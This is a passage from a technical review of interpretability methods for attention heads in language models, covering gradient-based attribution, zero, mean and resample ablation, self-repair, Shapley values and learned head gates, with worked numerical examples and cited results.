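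The small gradient is accurate for a change to one token, since blocking that token completely lowers the metric by only 0.02. Blocking both tokens lowers it by 0.98, but neither token's gradient reflects this larger effect. GIM computes the backward pass with a flatter softmax, which makes the gradient larger. Dividing the attention scores by 2 changes the weights to 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the same formula then gives 0.042, about four times as much.

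Testing a circuit corrupts every edge outside it at once, so the information from both useful tokens may be lost together, and the larger score is safer to use. Patching a single head leaves the rest of the model intact and able to compensate, so the true effect is often small, and a method that corrects for compensation will tend to exaggerate it. This would explain why GIM can do well when tested on circuits and badly when tested on single heads.

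The loss of accuracy with GIM varied widely. On names in GPT-2 Small, the error for the five most important heads rose from 18% with plain attribution patching to 55% with GIM. On years in Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 19.5% to 21.2%. GIM reduced the error only on years in GPT-2 Small, from 44% to 41%, but it identified slightly fewer of the top heads in that case.

Two details make the comparison less certain. Zhang and Wang say their version of GIM removes the compensation term from the softmax gradient, while GIM's own paper describes a change of temperature. If the term they removed is the weighted average in the slope formula, the slope in the example would rise from 0.01 to 0.49, a much stronger correction than a flatter softmax makes. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error over attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. So GIM may help with ordinary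 heads while overcorrecting the few that matter most.

Zhang and Wang did not include GIM in their benchmark table, so the evidence for its success on circuits and its failure on heads comes from different papers with different code. The pattern still makes sense, and the Gemma results show something similar within a single paper, where averaging the gradient improved one circuit score and worsened the other. Plain attribution patching is the better starting point for predicting the effect of patching one head. There is more reason to use GIM or an averaged gradient when choosing a set of edges that must work with everything else corrupted, but the resulting circuit still needs a direct test of faithfulness.

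## Evidence on the reliability of ablation and patching

Researchers judge gradient estimates by how well they predict the results of ablation or patching. These experiments measure the exact effect of one change to the model, but the change may not be the one the researcher intended, and its effect can be a poor guide to what the head does.

### Zeroing the right numbers

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 Small and found that it zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output instead of removing a head. The output projection has already added the heads together by that point, so every slice can contain contributions from all of them.

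Suppose a layer has two heads whose weighted averages of values are 2 and 1, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, $(3, 1)$. Removing the first head changes the output to $(1, -1)$, and removing the second changes it to $(2, 2)$. Zeroing the first entry of the output gives $(0, 1)$, which doesn't match the result of removing either head. The correct way to remove a head is to zero its weighted average before the projection.

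Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model is given four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the two methods' measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

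Comparing the faulty ablation with a gradient might not reveal the mistake. If a program takes the gradient with respect to a gate on the same slice of the output that the ablation zeroes, the gradient can accurately predict the ablation's effect, but neither number measures a head's influence.

### Floors, ceilings and controls

GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used as a comparison. Accuracy on arithmetic can't fall below zero, and removing a head can make the model much less confident on copying without changing its top choice. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer, which can rise or fall on both tasks.

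Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data. However, every example followed the same template, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other kinds of copying.

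The five heads may not be specific to copying. Each head's effect on copying minus its effect on arithmetic averaged 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). Huang reran the experiment once with 500 examples per task, and the average for the chosen heads fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the difference between chosen and random heads was clear (p = 0.001).

Three of the five GPT-2 heads are in layer 0, so they can't be induction heads, which depend on a head in an earlier layer. Removing them may simply disturb the input to the rest of the model. Arithmetic is also a weak comparison because a head can't support a skill the model lacks. A task GPT-2 Small does well would test specificity better.

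### Zero, mean and resampled values on one head

Huang used only zero ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place zero, mean and resample ablation on a single scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a true statement and a false one. If a component's activation is $a$ on the prompt under test and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

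$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the activation unchanged, and $-1$ replaces it with the partner's. At 0 the activation is halfway between the two and carries no information about which prompt the model was given.

For example, suppose part of a head's output is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, and later layers use the difference. The dose is the replacement value minus the average, 4. Replacing that part with zero on a true statement gives a dose of $-4$. Zero is well below 3, the value that indicates a false statement, so it is not neutral here. Replacing it with the average gives a dose of 0, and using a value from another statement gives $+1$ or $-1$.

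If the metric rises by 1 for each unit of this activation, zero ablation on a true statement lowers it by 5 and mean ablation lowers it by 1. Resample ablation lowers it by 0 or 2, for an average of 1. Mean and resample ablation have the same average effect here only because the metric is linear.

The three types of ablation measure different effects. Zero ablation estimates the effect of deleting the head, including any constant part of its output that later layers rely on. Mean ablation measures how much the metric depends on how the head's output varies across the chosen texts. Resample ablation measures the effect of having the head supply information from the wrong text, which can add misleading information as well as remove the right information.

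Mean ablation isn't neutral on every prompt. For two name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues found median doses of 0.03 and 0.00, but the dose fell outside $-1$ to $1$ on 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for the other. Some of these large doses may reflect small changes in activation, because the dose is calculated by dividing by the difference between the paired activations, which can be small.

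Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared how zero, mean and resample ablation of the same heads in Pythia-160M affect the divisor in layer normalisation. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the divisor shrinks too, which enlarges whatever remains. They examined the 2% of tokens where one head in the last layer contributed most to the right answer. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation.

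Write $\ell$ for the right token's logit and $D$ for the head's direct effect on it, which bypasses later components. If no later component reads the head's output and its replacement has no direct effect, removing the head changes the logit by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.3 and a ratio of 1.05, the logit rises by 0.185, although the head was supporting the right token. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises under zero ablation of another last-layer head. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or keeping the divisor fixed during the experiment.

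### Self-repair

Rescaling is one form of self-repair, in which the rest of the model makes up for part of an ablated head's contribution. Wang, Variengien and colleagues first found self-repair in the indirect-object circuit. After they ablated the name-mover heads, backup heads began to copy the right name, and the negative name movers suppressed it less.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later component contributes to this recovery. If component $c$ adds $x_c$ to the logit difference in the intact model and $y_c$ after the ablation, its share is

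$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the components after the name movers. Suppose a negative head goes from $-2.0$ to $-0.8$ and a backup head goes from 0.1 to 0.7. The negative head then accounts for two thirds of the recovery, even though it still works against the right answer. The real negative head, L10H7, lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the model favours the right name less, so L10H7 has less to suppress.

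*The Hydra Effect* found that when language models recalled facts, ablating one whole attention layer caused another to compensate. It also found that late feed-forward layers normally lowered the score of the most likely token. The models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation, because it trains a network to work with parts missing.

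Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

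When a head was ablated, normalisation alone offset about 30% of its direct effect on average. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to handle extreme values. Another part was offset by a few neurons that normally cancel some of what the head adds and stop doing so when it is ablated. In a Llama-7B layer of 11,008 neurons, the most active of these neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. The neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair.

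How self-repair affects a gradient estimate depends on how the later component responds. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in proportion to the head's output. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3, and the gradient estimate is also 0.3, although the head itself adds 1. If instead the neuron does nothing in the intact model and adds 0.7 only once the head's output falls below half its usual size, ablation still lowers the logit by 0.3, but the gradient estimate is 1.

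Ahmad and colleagues argue that the proportional kind explains self-repair. They varied the dose on one or two important neurons in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while the models judged statements true or false. They then fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component supports the right answer more as the earlier signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. When the strength of the signal from two name movers was varied in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, $-0.89$, which was about seven times as large as the next.

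These results are good evidence that the response is gradual, at least on the two tasks, but weaker evidence that it is linear. The doses used to check the fit lay between those used to make it, and on the true-or-false task a quadratic curve predicted the responses at those doses better than a line did. Beyond a dose of $-1$, the response levelled off. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out components elsewhere that switch on only after an ablation. If most self-repair is gradual, gradients should predict it fairly well for small changes, and less well for zero ablation, which can produce a dose far outside the range where the line fits.

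### When one head can replace another

Let $a$ and $b$ be the gates of two heads, and suppose that either head is enough to produce the right answer. The output is

$$m = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

In the intact model, both gates and the output are 1. The slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0. Removing one head also leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient estimate is exactly right for that removal. But removing both heads reduces the output to 0.

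If the model needs both heads, the output is the product $m = ab$ from earlier sections. Removing either head lowers the output by 1, as the gradient predicts. Removing both also lowers it by 1, although the two single effects add up to 2.

| | Either head is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head from the intact model | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient estimate of that effect | 0 | −1 |
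| Remove both heads | −1 | −1 |
| Restore one head after removing both | +1 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate of that effect | +1 | 0 |

A gradient can therefore match single-head ablation perfectly and still misrepresent what a head does. In the first model both heads look useless, and in the second each seems responsible for the whole output. Kadem and Zheng conclude that importance in such cases comes from the interaction between the heads rather than from either head alone.

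Testing heads in pairs would reveal the difference. But GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs and Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776, each pair needs a forward pass for every prompt, and testing pairs would still miss a function that three heads share. Removing the heads already known to matter and scoring the others again takes less computation. Setting $a = 0$ raises the slope for the second head from 0 to 1, so one more forward and backward pass is enough to find it. This works only if the researcher already knows one of the heads, because when both score zero, neither is an obvious one to remove first.

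### Shapley values

A Shapley value averages a head's effect over all the sets of other heads that might be present. With $n$ heads in total and $m(S)$ for the metric when only the heads in $S$ are in place,

$$\phi_h = \sum_{S \not\ni h} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[m(S \cup \{h\}) - m(S)\bigr]$$

The weights make $\phi_h$ the average change from adding head $h$ when the heads are added to an empty model one at a time in random order. The values always sum to the effect of having all the heads instead of none. Kadem and Zheng describe using these values to divide a prediction among input features, and the same formula applies to heads.

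In both two-head models, each head's Shapley value is ½. This avoids double counting and scores of zero, but it gives redundant heads the same score as heads that only work together, even though an engineer could safely delete one head in the first model and neither in the second.

Computing exact Shapley values for GPT-2 Small would require testing about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets of heads. Sampling is practical, but 200 random orders of the heads take about 29,000 forward passes per prompt. Most of the sets also leave out many heads, so much of the average comes from badly damaged models.

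Gradients can approximate Shapley values with less computation. The method raises all the gates together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient on each one, as Hao and colleagues do within a layer. If the metric is linear in each gate separately, as in the two examples, this average equals the Shapley value exactly. In the first model, the gradient falls from 1 to 0 as the gates rise, so it averages ½, the same as in the second model. In a transformer, the metric isn't linear in each gate, so the averages will differ from the Shapley values by an unknown amount.

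### Learning the gates

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, look for a set of heads that works well together. Like Voita and colleagues, they learn a gate for each head, but they keep the model's weights frozen so that the remaining heads can't adapt. The method has four steps:

1. Fit gates between 0 and 1 to minimise the loss on a task.
2. Starting from those gates, fit them again with a small pressure towards 1. Call the result $G^+$.
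3. Return to the gates from step 1 and fit them with a small pressure towards 0. Call the result $G^-$.
4. Score each head as facilitating by $G^-$, interfering by $1 - G^+$, and irrelevant by $G^+(1 - G^-)$.

If a head helps, its gate stays open even under pressure to close, and if it does harm, its gate stays closed even under pressure to open. The gate of an irrelevant head moves in whichever direction the pressure pushes it. In the model where either head is enough, pressure towards 0 can close one gate but not both. The head whose gate closes then counts as irrelevant and the other as facilitating, but another run could reverse these labels.

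Nam and colleagues found similar results in real models when they ran the method ten times for each task on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On grammar tasks in the smallest model, 72.1% of heads counted as facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.2% did in every run. For mathematics, the figures were 81.1% and 38.3%. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain several sets of heads that can each do the task. Noise in the fitting could also make labels change between runs. One could distinguish these explanations by ablating all the heads with changing labels together. Performance should drop sharply if the heads are redundant, but hardly at all if they are irrelevant.

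A fit takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, because each head adds only one number to learn. The extra time goes into repeating the fit, since a single run can label a useful head irrelevant.

Nam and colleagues also tested specificity by looking for gates that stop Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from working out a task from examples but let it follow written instructions, or the reverse. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the task was turning singular words into plurals, gates meant to block instructions lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, and accuracy with examples only to 92%. Gates meant to block examples lowered accuracy with examples to 0%, but they also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The two abilities therefore seem only partly separable.

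### Testing removal and restoration

Removing a head tests whether the model needs it for a behaviour (necessity), and restoring it tests whether it can bring the behaviour back (sufficiency). *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses both tests to choose sets of heads. Each prompt contains a total of 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions, and the metric is the logit difference between two answer words. The count effect $\Delta$ is the change in this metric when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

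To test removal, they zero the heads' outputs at the last position and measure the remaining effect, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$. To test restoration, they replace each output with its average from prompts with the other count and measure the shift towards the other result, $\Gamma$. The scores are

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{restoration} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

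Li and colleagues average the restoration score over both directions of patching. In a two-head model, this average is ½ for a single head whether either head is enough or both are needed, so they also report each direction separately. Suppose each gate is 1 at the high count and 0 at the low count. If either head is enough, putting one head's high-count output into a low-count prompt has the full effect, and putting its low-count output into a high-count prompt does nothing. If both heads are needed, the first patch does nothing and the second has the full effect.

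Li and colleagues start with the 384 heads of Pythia-410M and keep the half with the largest direct effects. They narrow these to 48 by testing each head individually, then build a set of up to 12 by repeatedly adding the head that most improves the average of the removal and restoration scores. This takes at most 510 set comparisons, far fewer than the number of pairs of heads. But the first cut uses direct effects, so it can discard a head that affects the output only through later heads.

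A single head scored 0.91 on removal and 0.97 on restoration when the Bs came first, but even 12 heads scored only 0.66 and 0.76 when the Cs came first. Random sets of heads matched by size and layer scored below 0.07 on removal in every ordering. The single-head result comes from one fixed pair of prompts, and the count effect it explains was the smallest of the four orderings tested.

In the other three orderings, using both tests instead of a simpler ranking of heads raised restoration by 0.08 to 0.11 but lowered removal by 0.02 to 0.05, so the best heads to remove are not always the best to restore. The chosen heads also had some influence outside the letter prompts. Eight heads selected on yes-or-no versions of those prompts lowered accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets.

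Li and colleagues use "sufficiency" in a limited sense. They patch the chosen heads while the rest of the model keeps running, so a high restoration score doesn't show that those heads could produce the behaviour alone. Testing that would require corrupting everything else, as in the faithfulness test for circuits.
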